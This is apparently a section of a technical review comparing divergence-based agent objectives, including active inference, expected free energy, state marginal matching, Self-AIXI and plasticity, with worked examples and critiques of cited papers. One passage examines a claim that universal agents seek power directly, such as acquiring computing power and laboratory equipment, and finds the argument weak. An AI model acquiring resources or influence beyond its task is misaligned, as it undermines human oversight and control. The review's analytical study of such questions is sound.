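| Screen | Average surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
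|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that minimises expected free energy looks at the clear screen. With exact inference, the joint divergence equals the risk alone, so an agent that minimises the divergence looks at the noisy screen.

### The entropy of the inputs

In an appendix, Hafner and colleagues list three differences between their framework and active inference. One concerns the objective itself. They write the joint divergence as expected free energy minus the entropy of the inputs, H(x). But the quantity that they label expected free energy is not the standard one. It is

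F = −E log τ(x | z) + E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z) )

which is ordinary variational free energy averaged over future inputs. Millidge and colleagues call it the free energy of the future. It contains log p(z | x) where the standard definition has log p(z), so G = F − I(x; z). Subtracting the joint divergence from the standard definition gives

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = G − H(x | z)

The joint divergence is therefore standard expected free energy without the penalty for noise. The two screens show how much the choice of definition matters. The appendix's text attributes the difference to "conditional input entropy", which fits the standard definition better than the equation beside it.

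| Objective | Clear screen (bits) | Noisy screen (bits) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard expected free energy, G | 2 | 3 | Clear |
| Free energy of the future, F | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Joint divergence | 2 | 1 | Noisy |

If every hidden state produces one definite input, the noise is zero and the joint divergence equals G. Otherwise G is larger. (In their 2021 paper on the origin of information seeking, Millidge and colleagues say that G is an upper bound on the divergence only when the information gain exceeds the input entropy. Their own equation implies the opposite condition, which discrete inputs always meet.)

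Hafner and colleagues point out that a designer can recover expected free energy by changing the target. For the standard version, the designer multiplies the target by p(x | z), the actual probabilities of the sensor's readings given z. These probabilities then cancel in the divergence, so the agent gains nothing from noise.

### Matching preferences or maximising them

Hafner and colleagues describe the practical effect as a difference between matching and maximising. An agent that minimises the divergence tries to receive inputs in the proportions its target specifies, whereas an active-inference agent, they say, seeks the most probable input. The 2021 paper by Millidge and colleagues turns this into a general distinction between two kinds of objective:

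evidence objective: maximise E log τ(x)

divergence objective: minimise KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) = −E log τ(x) − H(x)

Suppose an agent can freely choose between outcomes A and B, and its target gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Behaviour | Average surprise (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| A 80 per cent of the time | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
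| A half the time | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |

A maximiser always picks A because that gives the lowest average surprise, while a matcher mixes the outcomes 80 to 20. For a matcher, always choosing A is no better than tossing a fair coin.

Millidge and colleagues illustrated the same contrast with a target made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4. Under each objective, they fitted a second pair of curves by adjusting their centres and widths. The evidence objective produced a sharp spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced the whole target almost exactly.

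The two objectives agree when the target is sharply peaked. If the target is proportional to exp(reward), a ratio of 4 to 1 means that A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. Multiplying every reward by five raises the ratio to 1,024 to 1, and a matcher then picks A 99.9 per cent of the time. The scale of the rewards determines how often a matcher picks the worse option, but it doesn't affect an agent that only maximises reward.

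The contrast with active inference is less sharp than Hafner and colleagues suggest, because active inference also assigns probabilities to plans. In Friston and colleagues' version, a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G), where G is its expected free energy, apart from any prior habits. Suppose one plan is certain to lead to A and another to B, and their expected free energies are 0.32 and 2.32 bits. The plans then have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an agent that samples its plan accordingly mixes A and B exactly as a matcher does. An agent is a maximiser only if it always takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

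### Entropy as the source of information seeking

Millidge and colleagues argue that divergence objectives produce information seeking and evidence objectives don't. They start from the entropy term in the divergence, which splits into noise and information:

H(x) = H(x | z) + I(x; z)

(Their paper prints minus signs before both terms on the right.) An agent that wants varied inputs can seek inputs that depend on the hidden state, but it can also get variety from noise, as the two screens show. The identity therefore explains why information appears in the objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will look for it.

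They also go too far in saying that an evidence objective in effect requires the agent to minimise information gain, because it favours low entropy. Always choosing A lowers the entropy, but only as a side effect of avoiding B. When two behaviours have the same average surprise, as the two screens do, the evidence objective scores them equally, however much information each provides.

An agent with an evidence objective may even make a detour for information that helps it get what it prefers. Suppose that in the earlier T-shaped maze, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward, the target gives finding the reward a probability of 0.9. If only the final outcome counts, guessing has an average surprise of 1.74 bits, and visiting the cue first and following it reduces this to 0.15 bits. The agent therefore visits the cue, although its objective contains no term for information. A divergence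 minimiser would also visit the cue, but it would then go to the empty arm one time in ten to match its target.

An evidence objective does not reward the agent for information it never uses. Millidge and colleagues classify maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as an evidence objective because its agents explore only by randomising their actions. They classify KL control as a divergence objective, but note that researchers have applied it only where the agent can see the whole state and so has no hidden variable to learn about.

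### Probability matching in people

Mixing outcomes resembles probability matching, a well-known habit in human choice. If one option pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. They then win 82 per cent of the time, while always choosing the better option would win 90 per cent.

Millidge and colleagues cite earlier studies of probability matching, including Vulkan (2000) and Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), and suggest that people who match may be minimising a divergence. On this view, matching is a disadvantage in a simple, stable task but useful in a changing world, where exploring helps. They ran no new experiment, and they call for research into which objective people follow. Other researchers had already suggested that people match because they are looking for patterns or expect conditions to change.

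The divergence explanation also needs a particular target. If the target is a distribution over payouts that gives a payout a probability of 0.9, always taking the better option matches it perfectly, so the person has no reason to choose the worse one. If the target is instead a distribution over the options, with probabilities proportional to exp(expected reward), and a payout is worth 1, the person would choose the better option 69 per cent of the time. A payout has to be worth about 2.75 to raise this to 90 per cent. Minimising a divergence can therefore produce probability matching, but it reproduces the observed proportions only when the researcher chooses the target to fit them.

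### Do expressive models lead to large niches?

Hafner and colleagues propose that a more flexible world model gives an agent a larger niche, or range of inputs to settle into. They suggest that powerful world models could therefore make task rewards optional. By contrast, they propose that active inference leads to smaller niches where some situations are noisier than others.

In a building with eight rooms that all look different, a narrow model might give two of the rooms a probability of 1/2 each, while a broad model gives all eight 1/8. A matcher divides its time equally between two rooms under the narrow model and among all eight under the broad one. A maximiser with the broad model has no reason to prefer one room to another, so it can stay in the same one forever. The larger niche therefore depends on both a broad model and an agent that matches its target.

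This argument is weaker because world models in practice also learn. If the agent simply fits a flexible model to its experience, the divergence can fall to zero whether the agent stays in one room or visits all eight, as with the clear and noisy rooms earlier. The agent can then occupy a large niche but has no reason to seek one.

An agent that keeps a full belief about the parameters does have a reason to move, because its model initially predicts varied readings. With a uniform prior over eight readings, as in the earlier example, staying in one room produces 14.25 bits of surprise over ten visits, but only about 57.5 bits over a thousand, or less than 0.06 bits per visit. The incentive to move therefore fades as the routine becomes predictable. The framework of Hafner and colleagues covers both kinds of agent, but only the one with a full belief has this temporary incentive to seek a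 larger niche. They present the link between expressive models and adaptive agents as a hypothesis for future experiments.

### One optimisation or two

Another difference in the appendix is how an agent uses its objective. An active-inference agent first computes expected free energy to set a prior over plans, then minimises variational free energy to update its beliefs and choose its actions. The prospect of information gain affects what the agent does but not how it represents the past. Friston and colleagues still use this two-stage arrangement.

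With the joint divergence, an agent chooses its beliefs and actions to minimise the same quantity. Hafner and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent can learn representations that both explain its past inputs and support exploration. A robot might, for example, learn a compact code for camera images that also helps it work out where to look next.

There is a risk in letting future preferences influence present beliefs. Suppose a robot's evidence says that its battery is equally likely to be full or empty. It imagines the future by drawing a battery level from its belief, and the futures that follow an empty battery depart from its target by 1 bit more than the others. If the robot believes "empty" with probability b, the part of the joint divergence that depends on b is

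KL( belief ‖ evidence ) + b × 1 bit

This is lowest when b is 1/3. The robot becomes more confident that its battery is full only because an empty one would be bad. Setting beliefs by variational free energy alone would keep b at 1/2. Millidge and colleagues keep the agent's accurate model separate from the copy that contains its preferences partly because of a similar worry.

### Scoring every plan

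The remaining difference in the appendix is computational. Active-inference programs typically calculate expected free energy for every available sequence of actions, which means 1,048,576 sequences if four actions are available at each of ten steps. Hafner and colleagues avoid this by making the policy part of a single optimisation, so an agent can, for example, train a neural network to choose its actions.

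Listing plans and training a policy are different algorithms, and a designer could use either one to minimise expected free energy or the joint divergence. Kenny, who works within active inference, avoids listing plans by treating the agent's actions as the output of another hidden process whose course the agent has to infer. Computation then grows linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

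Friston and colleagues object to learned policies for a different reason. Information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so they argue that no fixed mapping from observations to plans can capture it, and that "one cannot learn to be curious". For example, a policy that receives only the agent's location would treat a second visit to the maze cue like the first. The objection is weaker for a policy that also receives the agent's beliefs, since it can learn to skip the cue once the agent knows where the reward is.

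### Where does the information term come from?

Supporters of active inference often present information seeking as a consequence of minimising free energy. They argue that an agent exists by keeping its free energy low, so it must expect its plans to keep it low too, and that expected free energy measures how well they will do so.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* disputes the last step. Millidge and colleagues argue that the natural extension of variational free energy into the future is F. Like the original, F compares an updated belief with a model and is an upper bound on average surprise. It also has a complexity term that grows with information gain, so they conclude that an agent minimising F would explore as little as possible. Since G is F minus the information gain, they say expected free energy rewards information "by construction".

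The screens support their main point but not the claim that F discourages exploration. F consists of these two costs:

| Screen | Complexity (bits) | Cost of inaccuracy (bits) | Free energy of the future (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noisy | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The clear screen changes the agent's belief more, but the updated belief also predicts the reading better, and the two effects cancel. If the target factors as Millidge and colleagues assume for expected free energy, F is just the average surprise under the agent's preferences. It neither rewards nor penalises information, so G's reward for information has to come from somewhere else.

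Subtracting the information gain also means that the objective is no longer an upper bound on the average surprise. F is never below the average surprise, so lowering F limits how surprising the inputs can be. With exact inference, G equals the average surprise minus the information gain. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more, without bringing its inputs any closer to what it prefers.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, the joint divergence applied to future states and inputs. It has the same information term as G and becomes variational free energy when the inputs arrive, so one quantity can serve both perception and planning. It also subtracts H(x | z), which they describe as a further incentive to explore. In the screen example, this incentive leads the agent to the noisy screen.

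Kenny finds a different problem with the usual derivation of expected free energy, which relies on two approximations. The first replaces the agent's belief after future inputs with its belief before them. The second replaces the model with the belief after those inputs multiplied by the preferred distribution of inputs. If both approximations were exact, states and inputs would be independent, and the information gain that the derivation is supposed to produce would be zero.

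Without the approximations, Kenny gets the joint divergence plus H(x). This is F, which Hafner and colleagues call expected free energy. Kenny says the active-inference literature has not used this quantity, although Millidge and colleagues note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković proposed an equivalent "predicted free energy" in 2018.

Friston and colleagues justify expected free energy separately, using an argument based on the physics of self-maintaining systems. *From pixels to planning* (2024) describes it as a universal objective that adds expected costs or constraints to mutual information. On that description, information is the starting point and preferences limit how the agent pursues it, so the information term doesn't need to be derived from variational free energy.

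### Kenny's single divergence

Kenny's own proposal does not use expected free energy. The agent's target is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and produces an input at each one. The agent minimises a single divergence between its approximate beliefs and this model, over a period that includes both past and future. Because the agent fixes past inputs at their observed values, the part of the divergence covering the past is ordinary variational free energy. The agent can also revise its beliefs about earlier states as new evidence comes in.

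For the future, Kenny assumes that inputs depend on states exactly as the model predicts, so p(x | z) = τ(x | z). The chain rule then leaves only a divergence over future states:

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = KL( p(z) ‖ τ(z) )

The agent chooses a plan by measuring the divergence between the states the plan would lead to and a preferred distribution of states. Kenny also suggests reversing this divergence, as Ortega and Braun did, because the agent could then evaluate it without approximating the states that each plan would produce.

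The simpler form shows how little the objective depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values, and the agent can read it with a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time or with one that is right half the time. If neither choice affects the state, the divergence over states is the same for both. The good sensor provides 0.92 bits of information, but with uniform preferences over the two readings, a preference penalty of 0.92 bits cancels this gain. For the useless sensor, both quantities are zero. The agent therefore has no reason to choose the good sensor unless its target favours that choice.

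Kenny warns that minimising the divergence might not increase information gain, for two reasons. Information gain appears in a lower bound on the divergence, not an exact expression for it. The preference cost in that bound also depends on the agent's predicted states and inputs, so it can rise along with the information. He still expects an agent that is unsure of its present state to seek information, because it cannot act reliably on its preferences until it knows that state. The sensor example shows that the divergence over states doesn't always provide this incentive.

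An advantage of Kenny's approach is that the standard method for updating beliefs can never increase a KL divergence. He says that no form of expected free energy has this guarantee, because none of them is a KL divergence. However, one form that he discusses, risk over states plus ambiguity, can be written as one. Let h(z) be the entropy of the inputs in state z, in bits. Then

KL( p(z) ‖ τ(z) ) + H(x | z) = KL( p(z) ‖ τ(z) × 2^(−h(z)) )

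The same updates work even though the new target need not sum to one. The extra factor gives less weight to states in which the agent's observations are noisy. The value of h is 0.08 bits for the good sensor and 1 bit for the useless one. If the states "using the good sensor" and "using the useless sensor" are otherwise equally probable, the factor raises the probability of using the good sensor from 50 to 65 per cent.

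### Planning with epistemic priors

In 2025, Nuijten and colleagues also presented planning as ordinary variational inference. They extend the agent's model with preference priors, which favour the outcomes the agent wants, and epistemic priors, which favour plans that should reduce its uncertainty. Minimising the variational free energy of this extended model gives expected free energy plus a complexity term.

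The agent can then use the same procedure to perceive, learn and plan. Nuijten and colleagues carry it out by passing messages between the parts of a graph that represents the model. Because each part calculates locally, the agent can spread the work across many processors or interrupt planning. Their 2026 version extends the method from fixed sequences of actions to policies that respond to events, and splits the problem by time step so it can handle larger environments. This removes much of the computational advantage that Hafner and colleagues claimed for the joint divergence.

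*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* asks where expected free energy comes from, and the joint divergence also changes the answer to that question. Expected free energy follows from minimising a variational free energy, but only after the designer has put a preference for information into the model as a prior.

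## Do other divergence frameworks reach the same terms?

Researchers outside active inference have derived similar terms from other starting points. They compare different pairs of distributions, and they don't always use "empowerment" to mean the influence of an agent's actions on its inputs.

### State marginal matching

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, wanted an exact definition of good exploration. (This is not the Lee who designed SLAC.) Many methods pay a bonus for states the agent cannot yet predict or has rarely visited. The bonus fades as the agent learns, so the finished policy may hardly explore at all. Lee and colleagues instead minimised the divergence between the states a policy visits and a target distribution over states:

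KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) )

They assume that the agent sees the full state, so x can stand for both the state and the input. p(x) is the chance of finding the agent in state x at a random step of an episode. A designer can give dangerous states a low target probability. With a uniform target, the agent maximises state entropy. Random variety also raises this entropy, so given the eight readings of the earlier clear and noisy rooms, this agent would also choose the noisy room.

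State marginal matching's formula is the joint divergence without latents, but it covers single states rather than sequences. Suppose an agent tours eight rooms in a fixed order, spending an eighth of its time in each. Its divergence from a uniform target over rooms is zero, but its divergence from a uniform target over eight-step sequences is 24 bits, because only one sequence ever occurs. State marginal matching therefore does not penalise a completely predictable tour, although a divergence over whole sequences would.

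#### Dividing the work among skills

To make complicated targets easier to match, Lee and colleagues use several policies, each with its own label z. Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x), so the reward for a state, log τ(x) − log p(x), becomes

log τ(x) − log p(x | z) + log p(z | x) − log p(z)

The first term favours states that are probable under the target. The second rewards a skill for reaching states that it rarely visits. The last two together are the reward from Variational Intrinsic Control, which is high when the agent's skill is easy to infer from the state. On average, the second term equals the entropy within a skill, H(x | z), and the last two equal the skill information, I(x; z).

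Their sum is always H(x). For example, an agent might have two equally likely skills in the building with eight rooms.

| How the skills behave | Entropy within a skill (bits) | Skill information (bits) | State entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers four rooms of its own | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both cover all eight rooms | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each stays in one room of its own | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues describe DIAYN and similar methods as almost performing distribution matching, because they reward skill information but leave out the entropy within each skill. Without that entropy term, two skills that split a whole building between them score the same as two that each stay in a separate room. State marginal matching gives these pairs different scores, but it doesn't favor distinct skills over identical ones. Dividing the states among skills may make the search easier without changing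 the objective.

In practice, the agent has to learn both p(x | z) and p(z | x), and errors in the two models have opposite effects. A poor reverse predictor makes the skills look less distinct than they are, which lowers the score. A poor model of p(x | z) makes familiar states look novel, which raises it. If only the reverse predictor q is imperfect, the average score is

−KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) − E KL( p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x) )

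This is the negative of the joint divergence for the target τ(x) q(z | x), so Lee and colleagues reached the same skill term a year before Hafner and colleagues, though for single states and without an action cost.

#### A reward that changes with the policy

The reward for a state falls as the agent visits it more often, so ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise it directly. Lee and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a policy that seeks rare states and a model that estimates how rare they are. If each responds only to the other's latest version, the agent can alternate between two halves of its world indefinitely. They therefore fit the model to the average of all policies so far. The agent explores by drawing one of those policies at random at the start of each episode.

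They argue that curiosity methods based on prediction error approximately optimise the same objective, because these methods also train a policy to seek errors that a model is trained to reduce. However, the result depends on what the model predicts. One of their examples, an inverse model, predicts an action from the states before and after it. This is the reverse predictor from empowerment, but the agent now gets more reward when the prediction is wrong. On the earlier panel, where one button lights a lamp and three do nothing, such an agent would press only those three. Its inverse model would have 1.58 bits of uncertainty about each press, and the agent would have no influence over the lamp. An agent that maximised realised empowerment would press the lamp button half the time.

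### Learning about the past from the future

In their 2021 paper on information seeking, Millidge and colleagues also start with a divergence over inputs alone, then add hidden states and actions. They define empowerment as the choice of future actions that maximises

I( future states ; future actions | past states and actions )

This differs from channel capacity, which is a maximum over distributions of actions. A single fixed sequence of actions has no entropy, so its mutual information with anything is zero, and every sequence would score the same. Letting the agent choose a policy rather than a fixed sequence solves this problem but gives realised empowerment. The formula also counts effects on hidden states that the agent never senses, which the original definition excludes.

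Millidge and colleagues explain the formula as maximising the information that the past and present contain about the future. This is yet another quantity, and it can be high without any control. For example, if a lamp flashes on a fixed timetable, its past predicts its future perfectly even though nobody is controlling it.

Their expansion of the divergence separates the past from the future. Let y be the hidden states and actions together, with y⁻ for the past and y⁺ for the future. Then

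KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) = E log[ p(x⁺ | y⁺) / τ(x⁺) ] − E log[ p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | y⁻) ] − E log[ p(y⁻ | x⁻, y⁺) / p(y⁻ | x⁻) ] + past mismatch

The first term is a preference cost. The second, which Millidge and colleagues call "generalized empowerment", compares how well the inputs identify future states and actions with how well past states and actions predict those future states and actions. The paper conditions this term on future inputs alone, but the equality requires conditioning on all the inputs. The third term, which they call latent filtering information, measures what future states and actions reveal about past ones. The past mismatch is constant.

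They illustrate the filtering term with a rat that has pulled a lever, unlocking either door A or door B. The term is supposed to make the rat find out which one is unlocked. Suppose the two doors are equally likely to be unlocked, the lever's effect is permanent, and the rat has uniform preferences over eight possible readings. It can check a door, watch a lamp that flickers at random, or face a blank wall.

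| What the rat does | Preference cost (bits) | "Generalized empowerment" (bits) | Filtering (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a door | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Watches the lamp | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Faces the wall | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The filtering term is 1 bit in every row because it depends on the future state of the doors, which reveals what the lever did whether or not the rat looks. The incentive to check comes from the term called generalized empowerment, even though checking has no effect on the doors, so that term is acting as information gain here. It can also reward an agent for watching hidden states that change by chance and that it can't control, such as the direction of a weather vane in the wind.

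Millidge and colleagues suggest that the filtering term may encourage agents to build causal models of their own actions. If the term used future inputs in place of future states and actions, it would at least encourage the rat to check a door, because it would be 1 bit for checking and 0 for the alternatives.

That change would have to come from outside the divergence, which ranks checking a door and watching the random lamp equally. The information terms cancel part of the preference cost, as they do in the joint divergence.

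### Self-AIXI and variational empowerment

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent, and no real computer could run it. It considers every computable environment, updates the weight of each as evidence arrives, and searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. It estimates the value of each action by assuming it will follow the mixture afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value and updates the mixture based on that choice.

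Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add a term to this rule. Their agent chooses the action a that maximises

value of a − λ log[ π*(a) / ζ(a) ]

where π* is AIXI's optimal policy. Setting λ to zero gives the original rule, which has no such term. Hayashi and Takahashi say that the addition draws the mixture towards the optimal policy, but a positive λ does the opposite. Suppose the optimal policy chooses left 90 per cent of the time and the mixture chooses it half the time. Left then incurs a penalty of 0.85λ, while right earns a bonus of 2.32λ. A negative λ would favour left, and the paper's appendix describes λ as positive in one place and negative in another. The agent would also have to know π*, which Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to do without.

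#### Is the added term empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi connect the term to empowerment through the information bound, which equals the true information minus the error of the reverse predictor. They replace the true probability of the actions, given what followed, with the optimal policy π*, and the reverse predictor with the mixture ζ. They then identify the error with KL( π* ‖ ζ ), so a mixture closer to the optimal policy has higher "variational empowerment".

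But a reverse predictor infers an action from what happened after it, while a policy depends only on what came before. Suppose an agent sets a switch by tossing a coin, and a lamp always follows the switch. The lamp identifies the setting with certainty, so the agent's influence is 1 bit. The policy gives each setting a probability of one half, so substituting it for the reverse predictor reduces the information to zero.

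Over several steps, the substituted formula can be positive because the policy may respond to inputs that arrive during those steps. It then equals the directed information from inputs to actions, which is plasticity rather than empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe the planning of universal agents as minimising a free energy, the divergence between two joint distributions over actions and later histories. This has the same form as the joint divergence. The exact preference cost would compare p(history | actions) with q(history), but they write −E log q(history | actions) and use an "approximately equal" sign.

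#### What converges

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected future reward approaches AIXI's. The proof requires that the candidates include the true environment and the agent's own policy. It also needs a condition on how Self-AIXI values actions it seldom takes, which they conjecture will hold except in exotic cases.

Hayashi and Takahashi go further and state that KL( π* ‖ ζ ) falls to zero. Equal expected rewards don't guarantee this. If two buttons give the same reward, AIXI may always press the left one while Self-AIXI settles on the right. The divergence between AIXI's policy and the mixture then grows without limit as the mixture's probability of pressing left approaches zero.

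Even a divergence of zero would show only that the mixture predicts the optimal policy perfectly, not that the agent had maximised its influence. If that policy always presses the same button, it is easy to predict, but the agent's actions carry no information.

#### The inference to power-seeking

Researchers usually explain power-seeking as instrumental, meaning that an agent gathers resources because they help it earn reward. In *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi argue that universal agents also seek power directly, because they maximise empowerment. If two regions offered the same short-term reward but one allowed more actions, an agent that maximises only reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more actions. A LessWrong post about the paper describes this behaviour as unavoidable in agents like AIXI.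 It adds that even an AI devoted purely to science might try to acquire laboratory equipment and computing power to widen its options.

An agent with a bonus for potential empowerment would prefer the region with more options because its designer gave it that preference. The original Self-AIXI has no such bonus, and its reward still converges to AIXI's, so the convergence result is not evidence of a separate drive for power. AIXI has no reason to prefer either region if both would always give the same reward, but it will seek control for the usual instrumental reason if greater control brings more reward later. The case for a direct drive depends entirely on reading the added term as empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

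### Influence in both directions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* measures empowerment as the directed information from an agent's actions to its inputs, and plasticity as the directed information from its inputs to its actions. It has no target distribution and minimises no divergence. The agent's actions are the environment's inputs, and vice versa, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence over Bob's moves is both her empowerment and his plasticity. If she has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet and so has more ways to influence him.

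The paper also proves that the two quantities compete. Over the same n steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log( number of actions or of possible inputs, whichever is smaller )

(The printed formula makes each interval one step too short.) The limit follows from the earlier conservation law, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either the actions or the inputs. For a two-position switch and a lamp, the limit over ten steps is 10 bits. An agent that controls the lamp and sets it by coin toss reaches 10 bits of empowerment, so its plasticity must be zero. The earlier agent that copied a flickering lamp had 9 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

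Below the limit, an agent can increase both. The limit also applies to each period separately, so an agent can mostly react in one period and mostly exert control in another.

The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The mouse's control increases from room to room until, in the last one, it controls the light completely. The first room offers the most scope for plasticity, and the last offers the most scope for empowerment. The first room only makes plasticity possible, because a mouse that ignores the lights has none in any room.

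The joint divergence can be the same in both rooms despite this difference. This happens when preferences are uniform, the reverse predictor is perfect, and the mouse makes the last light as unpredictable as a coin toss.

#### An agent that maximises plasticity

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* gives a method for maximising plasticity and tests it in small simulated worlds. One world has two states and two actions, and the agent's actions matter in only one of the states, the controllable one. The policy with the highest plasticity takes a fixed action in each state. It has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, because its action in the controllable state never varies and so transmits no information. The policy with the highest empowerment acts at random. In the controllable state, it chooses, two-thirds of the time, the action that keeps it there.

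In a larger grid, the agent can cross one bridge to a room where every move takes it to a random place, or another to a room where it can move freely. It heads for the random room. A deterministic environment always gives zero plasticity, because the agent's own actions determine everything it will observe. The earlier divergence minimiser also preferred a noisy room, but it valued varied inputs even if it ignored them. This agent needs unpredictable inputs to react to.

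#### What happens when a designer adds the terms

If the reverse predictor is perfect, the conservation law implies that the equally weighted sum of empowerment and plasticity is Hafner and colleagues' generalised empowerment. This sum is 10 bits for the agent that sets the lamp and 9 bits for the agent that copies it, so it barely distinguishes control from reaction.

Plasticity is also different from information gain. An agent can learn a great deal without changing its actions, or react to every flicker of a lamp without learning anything useful. The theorem about plasticity therefore doesn't prove that empowerment conflicts with information gain. A similar limit does apply to those two, however. Let w be an unknown fact about how the world works, such as the wiring of a lamp, and let the agent choose its action a independently of w. For a single input,

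H(x) = I(x; a) + I(x; w | a) + H(x | a, w)

The input's entropy divides into influence, information gain and noise. Suppose an agent sets a switch by tossing a coin and then looks at one of three lamps.

| Lamp | Influence (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to follow the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows or reverses the switch, with equal probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
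| Flickers at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Given its current beliefs, the agent has no influence over the second lamp, because it cannot yet predict what a setting will do. One trial reveals the wiring, and from then on the lamp gives it 1 bit of influence per setting. An agent that adds influence and information gain with equal weights is indifferent between the first two lamps on the first trial. It avoids the third lamp, which an agent that maximises input entropy would value as highly as the other two.

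The four constructions differ as follows.

| Construction | Distributions compared | Terms | Closest quantity to empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State marginal matching | States visited and a target over states | Preference, entropy within skills, skill information | Realised information between a skill and a single state |
| Past and future expansion | Inputs received and preferred inputs | Preference cost, "generalized empowerment", filtering | Information about future states and actions, with or without control |
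| Self-AIXI with an added term | The optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own actions | Expected reward, policy mismatch | Accuracy of self-prediction |
| Plasticity and empowerment | None | Directed information each way | Directed information from actions to inputs, realised or maximised |

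## What have experiments with the derived objectives shown?

Hafner and colleagues support their framework with agents that other researchers had already built, many of which worked well. Their success supports the individual terms more strongly than the derivation, because the designers of those agents chose their own terms and weights, often by trial and error. A direct test of the unification would train an agent on a whole divergence and compare it with agents that lack some of the terms or weight them differently. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 come closest to this test.

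### Matching a target distribution over states

Lee and colleagues trained agents by state marginal matching, which trains a policy to visit states in the proportions set by a target distribution. They first tested it in a small grid world with two hallways, where they could calculate every model exactly. At most positions, the agent's chosen move took effect only a tenth of the time, and otherwise it moved at random. The hallways crossed at a "noisy TV", a position whose randomness the experimenters could vary. Agents trained by state marginal matching learned to visit all positions equally. Agents that sought prediction errors, agents that sought rarely visited states and a maximum-entropy agent all favoured the noisy position. The agent with an inverse model covered the grid less evenly as the noise increased.

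The earlier noisy room attracted an agent with the same objective because randomness there produced extra readings, which raised the entropy. In the grid world, by contrast, the noisy position counts as one state however random the next move is, so staying there gains the agent nothing. The grid-world experiment doesn't show that the objective is safe from noise in general.

The next test used Fetch, a simulated robot arm with a block on a table. The target was uniform over positions of the arm and block, except that it discouraged making large movements, dropping the block and leaving the arm far from the block. After a million steps, state marginal matching had a state entropy at least as high as any baseline's. The baselines were soft actor-critic (a standard maximum-entropy agent), an imitation-learning method and three exploration methods. Lee and colleagues admit that the comparison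 is somewhat unfair, because their method maximises state entropy.

A more independent test used D'Claw, a real three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob. Lee and colleagues trained each method five times in simulation and ran each trained policy on the real hand for 100 episodes. State marginal matching turned the knob more than soft actor-critic did (p = 0.046) and reached wider angles both clockwise (p = 0.019) and anticlockwise (p = 0.001). It also covered a wider range of angles when both methods trained directly on the hand for about nine hours.

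Exploring without a task also helped the Fetch agent find unknown goals later. Its success rate was 20 per cent higher than the next best method's, and it needed a quarter as many episodes to match that method's performance.

However, much of this advantage came from averaging over past policies during training. Without it, Lee and colleagues' method did only about as well as the best baseline, which rewards prediction error. Using two or four skills instead of one helped, but less so when the method averaged over past policies. This fits the earlier point that extra skills can speed up the search without changing the objective.

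State marginal matching minimises a whole divergence, but that divergence doesn't include beliefs about hidden states or model parameters. The study therefore cannot show whether perception and action benefit from sharing an objective.

### The free energy of the expected future

The agent built by Tschantz and colleagues has beliefs about its model as well as preferences. Its objective is the free energy of the expected future, the joint divergence over future observations, states and model parameters. The agent trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and another network to predict reward. To choose an action, it samples 700 sequences of 30 actions, keeps the best 70 and samples new sequences around those. After seven rounds, it carries out the first action of the plan and plans again.

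| Task | Reward | Baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | Reward alone; reward plus a bonus for uncertain predictions | Optimal after one trial, while the baselines failed on average |
| Cup Catch | Only at the goal | The same two | All similar, levelling off after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping | At every step | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially higher reward |
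| Ant Maze | None | Random actions | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

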